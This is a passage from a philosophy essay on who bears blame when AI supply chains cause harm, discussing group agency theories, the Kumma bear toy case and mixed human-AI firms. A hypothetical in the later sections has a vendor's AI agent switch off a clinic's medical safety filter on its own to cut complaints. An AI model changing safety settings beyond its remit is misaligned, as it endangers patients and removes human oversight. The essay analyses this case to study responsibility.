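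Pettit and List illustrate the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths. List warns against concluding from this alone that the company must have been responsible. If an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, nobody is to blame, even though people may wish someone were. Holding the company responsible requires showing that the company itself is fit to be blamed.

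That makes the first premise depend on how a particular firm is run. A firm too chaotic to gather evidence or act on its own judgments may fail the conditions, so bad management could excuse it from blame. List suggests requiring powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show, before they may operate, that they have the procedures that make them fit for blame. If the ferry company could not have shown this, it should never have been allowed to run ferries. The proposal would prevent future responsibility gaps, but it does not address firms already operating without such procedures.

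The second premise is the more disputed. Pettit defends it with a version of the discursive dilemma in which every member rejects the outcome. In the original, the workers who own a company vote to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution, although each of them privately thinks one of the conditions for doing so unmet. Applied to the developer, the committee might have to release a model if wrong doses are rare, the filter catches them and the documentation is clear:

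| | Wrong doses are rare | The filter catches them | The documentation is clear | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | no | yes | yes | no |
| Product manager | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lawyer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the chair takes votes only on the three questions and derives the decision from the results, the developer releases a model that every committee member thinks it should hold back. Each member can truthfully say they opposed the release. They might also say that, like Pettit's workers, they had no way to see where their procedure was leading.

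Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, finds such arguments inconclusive because they overlook that we can fault individuals for badly assessing the reasons for or against a decision. Suppose the filter misses most wrong doses, but the researcher and the lawyer both voted that it catches them. If they never looked at the test results, they are to blame for that vote, whatever they thought about the release. They are excused only if their mistake was reasonable. But if every mistake on the committee was reasonable, given all the evidence the developer had, it is hard to see what the developer itself did wrong.

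A more recent paper, *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), attacks the same premise. It argues that members can vote strategically, so they control what the group comes to believe and are responsible for it. This describes the committee very well. The researcher alone could have stopped the release by voting that the filter does not catch wrong doses, which would have turned a two-to-one majority in favour into a two-to-one majority against. Either of the others could have done something similar. If strategic voting is allowed, Duijf and Van De Putte's result rules out a responsibility void here, because a "no" on any question can only count against release.

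A member who thought the release dangerous could have said so before the meeting ended, even if, as a defender of Pettit might object, people should not have to misreport their beliefs to avoid blame. That objection excuses only a member who did not know how the others had voted or what the chair would do with the votes.

Excuses unrelated to voting give the second premise better support. Pettit mentions several, including blameless ignorance, pressure from colleagues, and the reasonable belief that one's own part makes no difference. Large firms routinely produce blameless ignorance because they divide the work. One team may know that a product has a fault while another decides how to ship it, and neither may have had reason to talk to the other. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, denies that blaming only individuals leaves any deficit,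 even in cases like these. An individualist can look for a manager who should have brought the teams together, and sometimes there will be one. But Pettit's conclusion is most plausible when the arrangement grew up over years under a series of managers who each made sensible changes, because there may then be no individual who was seriously at fault, even though the firm had the information and the means to act on it.

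List holds that when a firm is responsible for harm, individuals in it can also be responsible for knowingly carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing the procedures behind it. However, he sees no reason to expect their shares of responsibility to add up to the firm's.

### The developer, the vendor and the clinic

The developer meets all three conditions for its decision to release the model. It was choosing whether to market a model with a known fault, and its own tests supplied the evidence. It could at least have delayed the release, even if a repair would have been too expensive. It didn't know about this clinic or this patient, but it could judge without that knowledge whether a model that gives wrong doses was ready for general use. If the release committee voted as in the first table and then let the vote on the conclusion decide, the developer acted against its own recorded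 judgments and would find it hard to plead ignorance.

The vendor's position depends more on its internal arrangements. It chose to leave the filter off and to say nothing about the developer's finding. Perhaps someone in a purchasing team filed the developer's report, and a product team that never saw it chose the default. Both teams might then have a fair excuse. The vendor's excuse would be weaker, because List's version of the judgment condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information, and a company has reasonable access to a report in its own files. The vendor also had control, since it could have sent the report to its customers or changed the default at any time. Of the three firms, it is the most likely to deserve more blame than its staff.

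Whether the clinic counts as an agent depends largely on who runs it. If one doctor owns it and makes every decision, the clinic's judgments are that doctor's. List and Pettit's argument for a separate group agent doesn't apply to a group with a dictator, and blaming the clinic adds little to blaming its owner. If several partners run it by a settled procedure, it can be an agent in its own right. The clinic faced a serious choice when it launched a medical chatbot with nobody to read the warnings. No one had told it about the wrong doses, which limits what it could judge, but it knew enough to ask whether a chatbot giving medical advice needed checking. Its control may also have been limited. A public clinic whose funders had abolished the nurse's post could not have kept the nurse, but it could still have delayed the chatbot.

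## Whether a supply chain is a group agent

The developer, the vendor and perhaps the clinic can each be an agent. That doesn't settle whether the three together form a fourth agent, the supply chain itself, which could deserve its own blame for the patient's harm. If they do, some of the blame the firms escape through their excuses might belong to the chain. If they don't, a complaint against "the AI supply chain" has to be a complaint against particular firms.

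The case against the chain runs as follows:

1. A group agent needs a procedure that forms judgments for the whole group, revises them when the evidence changes, and gets the members to act on them.
2. A supply chain has only contracts between pairs of firms.
3. Such contracts coordinate what the firms do without giving them a common view.
4. So a supply chain is not a group agent.

The first premise follows from List and Pettit's conditions, provided that "procedure" covers more than voting. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navy crew worked out its ship's position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another plotted the lines on a chart. The team kept finding and correcting the position without voting, though no sailor taking a bearing could have given it alone. Three firms could in principle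 do the same if the developer's test results and the clinic's staffing records were brought together and changed what all three did, but in the dosage case the two were never combined.

Tollefsen would drop the procedure and ask whether outsiders can explain the group's conduct by its beliefs and aims. The chain does badly on this test too. An observer who treats it as one agent has to suppose that it recklessly launched a medical chatbot, knowing about the wrong doses and knowing that nobody was reading the warnings. Treating the firms as three agents, each ignorant of something, explains the same events without supposing recklessness, and better predicts what each firm would do if it learned the missing fact.

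The second premise is too simple, because a vendor also sets a usage policy, monitors its customers and can suspend them. A rule and the means to detect and correct breaches of it look rather like the parts of an agent.

### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talked to its owner through a commercial language model. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested the bear for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though the owner could choose another model on a web page. In the default setting, the bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. In conversations of up to an hour, the GPT-4o version described sexual practices in detail and raised others that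 the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers thought it unlikely that a child would ask the questions the way they did.

OpenAI was both the developer and the API vendor in this chain, and it did not allow children under 13 to use its models. When Murray and colleagues asked about toymakers, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require firms that deploy its models to "keep minors safe". It said it also gave firms some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. The researchers could not tell whether a toymaker had to use the tools. In August 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged, much as the developer does in the dosage case, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The bear gave its worst answers in long conversations.

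After the findings became public, OpenAI suspended FoloToy that month for violating OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit. According to AFP, FoloToy then said on its website that the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

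Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy had resumed sales after what it called a full week of review, and that its web page now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. OpenAI later contradicted the headline, telling PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, Landymore reported in 2026 in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

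PIRG also tried signing up as a customer of five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. The testers then built a simulated talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

The bear has improved. When PIRG retested it for its 2026 report, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Pendley's *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (2026) notes that the researchers found it harder than before to tell which model the bear was using. Pendley, a trial lawyer, wants toymakers to run new safety tests whenever they change AI providers.

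Retailers have some control as well. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. On 3 December, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many of the toys and introducing strict checks on new ones.

The firms along this chain had a good deal of control, but each exercised it separately. OpenAI wrote the policy, and could change it, without FoloToy. If every customer obeyed such a policy perfectly, they would be carrying out OpenAI's judgments, much as the members of a group with a dictator carry out the dictator's. That would be a reason to hold OpenAI responsible for more of what happened, but it would not make OpenAI and FoloToy one agent.

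OpenAI acted after an outside group had bought the bear and talked to it, so either OpenAI's monitoring had missed such conversations or nobody had acted on what it found. Even perfect monitoring would have informed only OpenAI, which would then have formed its own view.

The power to suspend a customer is the strongest of the three controls, but even this did not give the chain a committee's ability to change a decision it finds mistaken. OpenAI could stop supplying a model for the bear, but it could not decide what the bear should say on another firm's model, and FoloToy was selling the bear again within weeks. The two firms had no joint body that could decide whether the bear was fit for children. The third premise therefore holds for this chain, and probably for most chains in which customers sign up online.

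### Weaker kinds of group

Several philosophers describe groups that act together without meeting List and Pettit's conditions. A supply chain might be such a group even if it has no mind of its own.

Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention has the lightest demands. Two people share an intention to paint a house if three conditions hold:

- Each intends that the two of them paint it.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
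- All of this is common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Two people's plans for painting a house don't fit together if one insists on red all over and the other on blue. Their reasons can differ, though. One may want a prettier street and the other a higher price for the house.

A vendor and a clinic that designed a chatbot together could meet these conditions. In the dosage case, the vendor intended to sell access and may not have known what the clinic was building. The two may also have had different expectations about the filter. Bratman requires only that the parties intend their plans to fit, so a mismatch does not by itself rule out a shared intention, but firms with that intention would normally have compared their plans. The developer and the clinic are even further from meeting the conditions, because neither knew of the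 other's plans. Even when the conditions are met, they do not create a new agent. The shared intention consists of the parties' own intentions and the links between them, so any blame would fall on the parties.

Contracts satisfy Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment more easily than other theories of group agency. People are jointly committed when each has openly expressed readiness to commit with the others to doing something as a body, and all of them know it. None of them can then cancel the commitment alone, and each may rebuke another who breaks it. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other has a complaint that a stranger on the same path would not have. Gilbert calls people committed in this way a plural subject.

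For Gilbert, an agreement is a kind of joint decision, so a signed contract should create a joint commitment between the firms that sign it. The dosage case would then contain two plural subjects, the developer with the vendor and the vendor with the clinic, but not one made up of all three. Gilbert accepts that people who have never met can be jointly committed, so distance alone does not exclude the developer and the clinic. But these two have not expressed to each other any readiness to be jointly committed. A clinic that accepts the vendor's terms expresses its readiness to the vendor, and even that commitment is weak if the terms let the vendor withdraw at will. The developer also lacks the right to rebuke the clinic that a joint commitment would give it. If the clinic drops its nurse, the developer can criticise it as any outsider could, but the clinic has broken no commitment to the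 developer.

Raimo Tuomela set three conditions for what he called a we-mode group, which together require more than an agreement. The members act for reasons that the group gives them, they are "in the same boat" with respect to its goals, and they are collectively committed to its ethos. The ethos is the group's basic goals, values and norms, which the members accept together and can change only together. People who cooperate for private reasons are in the I-mode, even if they work together smoothly.

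Firms in a supply chain normally cooperate in the I-mode, meaning that each acts for its own reasons rather than the group's. A usage policy is the closest thing they have to an ethos, or a set of shared goals and rules, but one firm writes it and can rewrite it. The firms also don't succeed or fail together, because OpenAI could stop supplying the bear and carry on with the rest of its business.

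There is good reason to apply Tuomela's conditions strictly, because members of a we-mode group bear some responsibility, as members, for what the others do on its behalf. A member who took no direct part in a wrong can escape at least part of this responsibility by publicly opposing the wrong beforehand. If the dosage chain were such a group, the developer would be partly responsible for the clinic's decision to do without a nurse, which the developer had never heard of and so could not have opposed. Tuomela also thought that even a we-mode group is an agent only in an extended sense, because its members construct its attitudes for it.

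Stephanie Collins sorts groups into three types in *Group Duties* (2019). A collective has a rational group-level decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. This procedure must be distinct from how any one member decides alone, and the members are committed to going along with its results. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it, as the campaigners in a loose protest movement might be. Any other collection of agents, such as the people who happen to be in a pub, is a combination.

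The dosage chain is a combination on this division, because the firms were not responding to one another in pursuit of a common goal. All three would have said that they wanted safe answers for patients, but the vendor kept back the developer's finding and the clinic told nobody about the nurse. If some neighbouring firms shared incident reports and adjusted to each other's problems, they would form a coalition. Collins holds that only collectives can have duties as groups. Whether separate firms deserve blame for failing to form a collective is a different question.

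### Replacing the vendor

On French's account, a firm stays the same group when its staff change. Suppose that the clinic in the dosage case moves to another vendor a month after the accident. Its patients still see the same chatbot, but the contract has different terms and the model may come from a different developer. If the patient then demanded an apology from "the supply chain", it would be hard to say whether that meant the chain with the old vendor or the one with the new vendor.

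On Gilbert's account, a plural subject can admit new members if the existing ones agree, and on Tuomela's, a group's ethos can outlast the people who first accepted it. Both accounts require the old and new members to share something. When the bear moved from OpenAI to Coze, FoloToy's brand, product and web page lasted, but all of these belonged to FoloToy, so they show only that one firm persisted. A chain may still be a useful unit for investigating how a particular answer came about, since the investigator can fix the list of firms at the time of the answer and ignore later changes.

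### Four arrangements

Whether the firms form an agent depends on how they organise themselves, and the dosage case would look different under other arrangements.

Suppose that one company trains the model, runs the computers and owns the clinic. The developer's finding, the filter setting and the nurse's post would all come under the same management. The company could still fail to connect them, but it would have the information in its own files and could not blame a supplier.

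In a second arrangement, three separate firms set up a joint governing board for the chatbot. The board can demand test results and staffing records, it decides by majority when to launch and how to set the filter, and the firms have to comply. If the board votes on the premises, as the release committee could, it might hold the chatbot back even if two of the three firms would have launched it. This arrangement is enough to form a group agent, though only on matters within the board's remit. But if every firm has a veto, the board will often have no view, and if it can only advise, the firms remain three separate agents.

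A board would also change what there is to blame. If it had approved the launch despite knowing about both the wrong doses and the missing nurse, it would have known something that none of the three firms knew in the original case.

A platform with binding policies is the arrangement closest to the Kumma bear case. The vendor sets rules for thousands of customers, watches for breaches and suspends offenders. It can control its customers more tightly than partners control each other, but the customers don't control the vendor. The clinic's knowledge becomes part of a joint decision only if the vendor chooses to ask for it.

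Lastly, the clinic might download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The supply chain then has no API vendor. The developer cannot monitor the clinic's use of the model or suspend its access, and may never learn that the clinic exists, though a licence may still forbid certain uses.

| | List and Pettit | Bratman | Gilbert | Tuomela | Collins |
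|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | an agent | staff may share intentions | staff can be jointly committed | we-mode if staff accept the ethos | collective |
| Joint board | an agent within the board's remit | firms probably share an intention | one commitment among all three | we-mode if firms act for the partnership's reasons | collective |
| Platform with policies | no agent beyond the separate firms | only between firms that plan together | separate commitments in pairs | I-mode | usually a combination |
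| Open-weight model | no agent beyond the separate firms | none | at most a licence | I-mode | combination |

List and Pettit, like Collins, would say that agency begins somewhere between the platform and the board. On Gilbert's theory, a plural subject forms much earlier, when any two firms sign an agreement, though one that includes every firm needs something like the board. Tuomela's standard is the hardest to meet, because a board whose delegates only protect their own firms' interests would still be in the I-mode. On Bratman's theory, no further agent appears at any point.

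Real chains do not always fit one row. A vendor might run an ordinary platform for most customers and a joint safety committee with a few large hospitals. It would then be part of a group agent with those hospitals but not with a small clinic. In general, an AI supply chain is not a group agent merely because its firms depend on one another. The firms can become one, but they have to set up a joint decision-making procedure.

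### Teubner on networks

In *The Many-Headed Hydra* (1993), the legal theorist Gunther Teubner argued that franchises and close supply networks are a hybrid of contract and company, and he objected to the habit of treating every business relationship as one or the other. When a franchised restaurant acts for its own profit, it also acts for the chain. Teubner therefore wanted the law to attribute such an act twice, once to the individual firm and once to the network.

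The argument for extending liability to the network is that the firms that profit from coordination would then pay for its failures. These firms get many of the advantages of a large coordinated business. But if the law treats their relationship as only a set of separate contracts, an injured outsider may have a claim only against the firm at the edge of the network, which may be the poorest of them.

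In *Networks as Connected Contracts* (2011), Teubner was more cautious about when this applies. Two-party contracts count as connected, roughly, if they refer to one another, they serve a common project, and the parties cooperate closely. AI supply chains often meet the first requirement, since a vendor's terms may pass on the developer's rules. The other two are doubtful for a customer who signed up in 15 minutes with a credit card, but much more plausible for a hospital that spends a year adapting a model with the developer's engineers.

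A duty to pay does not require a group agent. Firms can pay into a common fund, or each can cover a share of the loss, even if the network forms no judgments of its own. Teubner did call networks collective actors, but on the ground that people and the law attribute actions to them. Attribution can settle who owes money, because the law is free to assign debts. But whether a network deserves blame depends on whether it could judge its options and act on that judgment, and attributing actions to it does not give it that ability. Teubner could therefore be right about network liability even if the dosage chain, as a chain, is blameless.

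### Blaming a group before it is an agent

*Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order* (Tinnevelt, 2009) examines a further proposal by Pettit, for groups that are not yet agents. Parents treat young children "as if they were fit to be held responsible", which helps them become so. Pettit thinks the same can work for nations. A nation is a loose collection of people that acts only through its government, and Pettit calls it an embryonic group agent. If others blame only the government for an atrocity, the people have little reason to change how they are governed, but blaming the whole nation gives them an incentive to challenge the government and reform the constitution.

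Pettit's proposal concerned nations, but it extends to firms. If patients, journalists and regulators blamed the supply chain as a whole for the wrong dose, the three firms might respond by sharing test results and setting up a joint board. The chain could then become the agent its critics had treated it as. Never blaming loose groups would also let firms escape collective blame by choosing not to organise.

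The obvious objection is that this blames the chain before it is an agent that can deserve blame. On the day the patient took the wrong dose, the chain had no means of forming a judgment about the chatbot. If the firms set up a board a year later, the board may deserve blame for what it does from then on, but creating it cannot put the chain at fault for what happened earlier. Pettit does not claim that nations are already fully fit for blame, and blaming them is meant to have an effect on them. But in that case blame is a form of training, and its success would not show that anyone deserved it.

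Tinnevelt adds that the training works only above some threshold of ability. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wetting his pants may teach him something, but holding him responsible for being unable to read is senseless. A people under a totalitarian regime may have little room to restrain its government, so blaming the people could be pointless or even make things worse. Tinnevelt also asks whether individual members could clear themselves by speaking out or would have to leave.

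A supply chain is probably further below the threshold than a nation, which at least has a government that decides in its name and that its members can try to change. The dosage chain has no such body, and a clinic that accepted a standard contract has about as much say over the vendor's practices as Tinnevelt's citizen has over the regime. The clinic could leave, but it would face the same problem in another chain.

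Cases involving AI toys also suggest that blame works better when it is directed at a specific company. PIRG named FoloToy and OpenAI, and both companies acted within days. The child safety groups wrote to Amazon and eBay, and Amazon began removing toys less than two weeks later, though the timing doesn't prove that pressure caused either response. By contrast, nobody could identify the maker of My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy sold in Britain that told a BBC reporter "I can't help with killing you" when she asked what the word "sexual" meant. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible makers, and still could not find out who made it. The BBC therefore could not ask the maker for an explanation, and blaming the toy's whole supply chain would not have produced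 one.

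## Groups that include AI systems as members

Theories of group agency usually assume that a firm's members are people. Firms now also give jobs to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as changing a setting or sending a message, without a person choosing each step. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that designers speak of manager agents, reviewer agents and legal review panels, although such systems do not experience responsibility as a moral burden. When an AI agent makes a decision that used to be an employee's and it turns out badly, it is unclear whether the firm is still to blame.

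A variant of the dosage case shows the difficulty. This time the vendor ships the filter switched on, and an AI agent manages customers' settings to reduce complaints. The agent finds that the clinic's filter produces many warnings that nobody opens, so it switches the filter off. Nobody at the vendor approves or notices the change. Everything else is as before, and the patient takes the wrong dose.

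### Members and tools

The simplest reply is that the AI agent is a tool the vendor used to switch off the filter. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) takes this view, comparing AI systems to the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of an organisation, which increase what the organisation can do but leave all responsibility with people. Porter and colleagues reduce an institution's agency to that of its human members, which commits them to a similar view.

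Others would count some AI systems as members. *AI Declaration*, a philosophy paper in progress, argues that AI systems can change social facts by what they say, as an official does by approving a claim. A companion paper, *(AI)gential Replacement*, holds that an AI system belongs to a group if it fills an "agential role", a position with the power to make decisions that count as the group's own, even if the system has no consciousness or intentions. This account is meant to exclude machines that are merely useful, such as a firm's printers, without implying that a firm run almost entirely by AI has almost no members. The vendor's agent seems to qualify, because the setting it chooses counts as the vendor's.

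*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes a different test, under which people and machines form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and they interact in a stable way. A radiologist and a diagnostic program might pass, even if neither has authority to commit the hospital to a course of action.

Whether an AI system is called a "member" of a firm or a "tool" matters less for blame than it may seem. A tool can also do things that nobody at the firm chose, and in either case blame still depends on whether people had enough to do with the result.

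### Storrs-Fox's argument

The Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argued in July 2024 that mixed groups of people and AI agents may often escape blame for what they do. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent is to blame for an act only if it can grasp moral matters and could have brought that grasp to bear on the act.
2. A group grasps moral matters through its members.
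3. Current AI systems do not grasp moral matters.
4. So a mixed group can bring a moral grasp to bear on an act only through its human members.
5. So a mixed group is to blame for an act only if its human members played a suitable part in producing it.

The first premise explains why people may be annoyed with a dog that dirties the carpet but do not think it guilty. Storrs-Fox illustrates the second premise with the aircraft maker Boeing, whose staff can recognise that the company was wrong to cut corners. The company can act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.

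A firm that adds AI members can still understand moral considerations as long as some of its members are people, but that understanding may not inform every act. The vendor may employ a hundred people who would have seen that a medical chatbot needs its filter. If none of them had any say over the clinic's setting, the vendor may not be to blame for switching the filter off, however bad the result.

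Storrs-Fox questions whether the vendor's human employees form a separate group that could be blamed, comparing them to a company's left-handed employees. The left-handed employees are probably not a group agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole, and they have no goals or actions of their own. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents would not turn the left-handed ones into a group agent. The only group agent might be the mixed group of humans and AI agents.

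This reply works well for employees who are scattered among AI agents and coordinate only through them. It works less well for a firm with a board of directors, because the directors meet, follow a procedure and make decisions together. If the vendor's board decided to let an AI agent manage safety settings, the board is a group of people who can be blamed for that decision. Storrs-Fox claims only that many possible mixed groups contain no such human group, which may be true of future firms even if it is not true of most present ones.

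He also considers blaming only the individuals in the group. His example is Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Each person's share of the blame might be very small, and he thinks only the British state was fully culpable.

### What counts as a suitable part

Storrs-Fox did not say which roles people must fill, but promised to do so later. In March 2026, his *Peer-Reviewed Publications* list included two unpublished papers, one under revision on group agency and AI, and one in progress with Kenneth Silver and Ziad Elsahn on corporate responsibility for AI decisions. Another draft, by the same philosopher as *AI Declaration*, proposes a similar condition, that morally capable members must be suitably spread across a group's roles and stay connected to its actions, but it also leaves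 open what counts as suitable.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suggests some candidates. He thinks people can be responsible for what a firm does through the roles of carrying out, authorising or designing, and that these roles apply to AI systems too. In the vendor's case, an employee might have changed the setting on the agent's advice, approved a change that the agent proposed, or given the agent its goal and permissions.

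If only the first two count as a suitable part, a firm can escape blame by removing people from its decisions, which rewards conduct that ought to be discouraged. If designing the system always counts, the condition excludes almost nothing, since somebody sets up every AI agent. A middle position would count the design role only when the designer could reasonably have foreseen that kind of act. The vendor would then have a weak excuse, because safety warnings annoy customers and an agent told to reduce complaints is quite likely to turn the warnings off.

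Requiring a person's approval would not settle who is responsible for harm. *AI and the future of IR* (Erskine, 2024), a study of moral agency in international relations, describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find and track targets by itself. It fires only after a human operator enters a password and gives a manual command. Erskine worries that operators will accept whatever target the machine selects. This would be automation bias, the tendency to take a computer's answer as correct without looking for contrary evidence.

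The vendor could have a similar problem if one employee had to approve three hundred of the agent's changes a day. The employee would have formally authorised the change to the clinic's filter, but with no real chance to think about patients. On Storrs-Fox's first premise, that authorisation is probably not enough to make the vendor blameworthy for the change itself, though the vendor could still be to blame for giving one person more changes than they could properly review.

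Erskine's broader concern is that people who rely on machines come to feel less answerable for the results, as if the machine had taken on some of the responsibility. (Observers may judge differently. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that they shift responsibility on to the human member of such a team.) Erskine thinks people are wrong to feel less answerable, since the machine can't bear any blame. An employee who approves a change jointly with an AI agent is in the same moral position as one who approves it alone using a spreadsheet.

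### Whether an AI system could supply the moral judgment

Storrs-Fox's conclusion would not follow if the AI agent could grasp moral matters itself. List thinks this is possible in principle. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social "hardware" instead of electronics. He argues that if a company can bear responsibility without being human, electronic hardware should not prevent an AI system from bearing it either. The system would have to pass the same test of moral judgment, information and control as a company.

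List would also resist the second premise. When a referee suggested that a company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, he replied that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the company responds. Suppose AI agents ran the vendor's entire complaints procedure and reliably changed bad decisions when patients gave good reasons. List could count the vendor as responsive to those reasons, but Storrs-Fox would ask which member understood them.

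The agent in the variant also fails List's test, because no judgment about patients affected its choice of setting. It chose the setting to reduce complaints, though it might write a sensible paragraph about patient safety if asked. List did not claim that the systems of 2021 qualified as moral agents.

List partly concedes a weakness in his parallel between firms and AI systems, which is that people make up a firm but only design and operate an AI system. He compares designers to parents, who help to form an adult child but are not normally responsible for what the child does. The comparison helps the vendor less than it might seem to, because parents do not give their adult children a goal and a list of permissions, as a vendor does with an AI system. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations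 and AI agents are too different for corporate responsibility to be the right model. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, deny that anything engineered could have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

Erskine distinguishes three kinds of moral agent: human beings, institutions, and "synthetic" agents, meaning machines that could bear duties of their own. She accepts that synthetic agents are conceivable but found no examples in 2024. To qualify, a machine would need what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act otherwise for its own reasons. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds and fires on targets without human help, does not qualify because it still carries out its makers' plans.

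An institution can meet this standard. After the accident, the vendor can review what happened, decide that its goal for the agent was bad, and write a new policy on filters. An AI agent that edits its own instructions comes closer to meeting the standard than the Phalanx does, but it evaluates those instructions by standards it acquired in training. People also judge their upbringing partly by values they acquired from it, so Erskine's test needs an account of how much independence is enough.

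### The people whose judgment a model carries

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) rejects the claim a vendor might make that its agent "went rogue". He argues that a model's conduct reflects human judgment from four main sources: the data it learned from, the rankings people gave its answers, the written principles its developer trained it on, and the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it. Borrowing from the sociologist Bruno Latour, he compares a trained model to a speed bump. Just as the bump still slows drivers as its engineer intended long after the engineer has gone home, the model's conduct continues to reflect its contributors' judgments after their work is done.

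Singhal infers that responsibility has to be traced back through the model to these people. He approves of European rules that follow an AI product from its provider to its deployer, but objects that they do not address where the model's judgment came from. He suggests that incident reports should record who decided as well as what the model did.

In the variant, this adds a second supply chain inside the first. The vendor's agent probably runs on a model that some developer trained, perhaps the same one that made the chatbot's model. Whoever ranked that model's answers may have preferred quick solutions to cautious ones. If many vendors use the same model to manage settings, this flaw could lead it to switch off filters at all of them. Singhal stresses this danger because every copy of a model has the same defects, so a second copy may miss a mistake that a second person in an ordinary institution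 might catch.

But many of the contributors to an AI system's judgment will be blameless. Singhal accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated, and he says that people and institutions should be held responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, a worker who ranked answers years earlier and had never heard of the clinic deserves little or no blame. The manager who told the agent to reduce complaints, and let it change safety settings, deserves much more.

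### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's *Artificial agents* (2024) offers a way to describe that manager's fault. It distinguishes operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, who design it, maintain it or set the conditions in which it works. Organisations have both, but fully autonomous machines have only enablers. When an AI agent takes over an employee's job, the firm loses an operator and becomes more like a machine in that respect.

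Those who enable a harm can be indirectly to blame for it. A drunk driver who could not avoid a crash is still to blame for having driven, and someone who sabotages another person's car can be to blame for the accident that follows. Likewise, the vendor's manager did not switch off the filter but may be to blame for making it likely that it would be switched off.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting, and the definition is contradictory.

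The argument succeeds against gaps defined in this way. It does not rule out a responsibility shortfall, because a harm can seem to call for more blame than anyone can fairly bear, even if it does not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute this appearance to people imagining a human doing what the machine did and expecting the same amount of blame. List makes this comparison explicitly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if the machine is not a moral agent, a young child would be a better comparison, and nobody blames a young child.

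They would replace the responsibility gap with a "control gap", which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. The control required depends on the risk the agent poses to others, and they accept that standards may be stricter for machines than for people. The vendor's agent could switch off a medical safety filter but could not respond to the reasons for leaving it on. The control gap therefore began when the vendor gave the agent that power, and would have existed even if no patient had been harmed.

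The enablers of an artificial agent have a duty to close such gaps, as does the agent itself if it is a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this, which would look as follows at the vendor:

- Moral agency: build an agent that can recognise and act on the reasons for protecting patients.
- Human control: give an employee the time, information and authority to refuse the agent's changes.
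- Safety engineering: deny the agent permission to change safety settings.
- Social control: forbid AI agents to manage medical services, through regulation or an industry rule.

The third option is probably the easiest. It makes the agent's insensitivity to moral reasons less dangerous without reducing it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks criticise List's proposal to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings if their legal representatives take over responsibility for them. The proposal settles who must answer for a harm but does not make the harm less likely.

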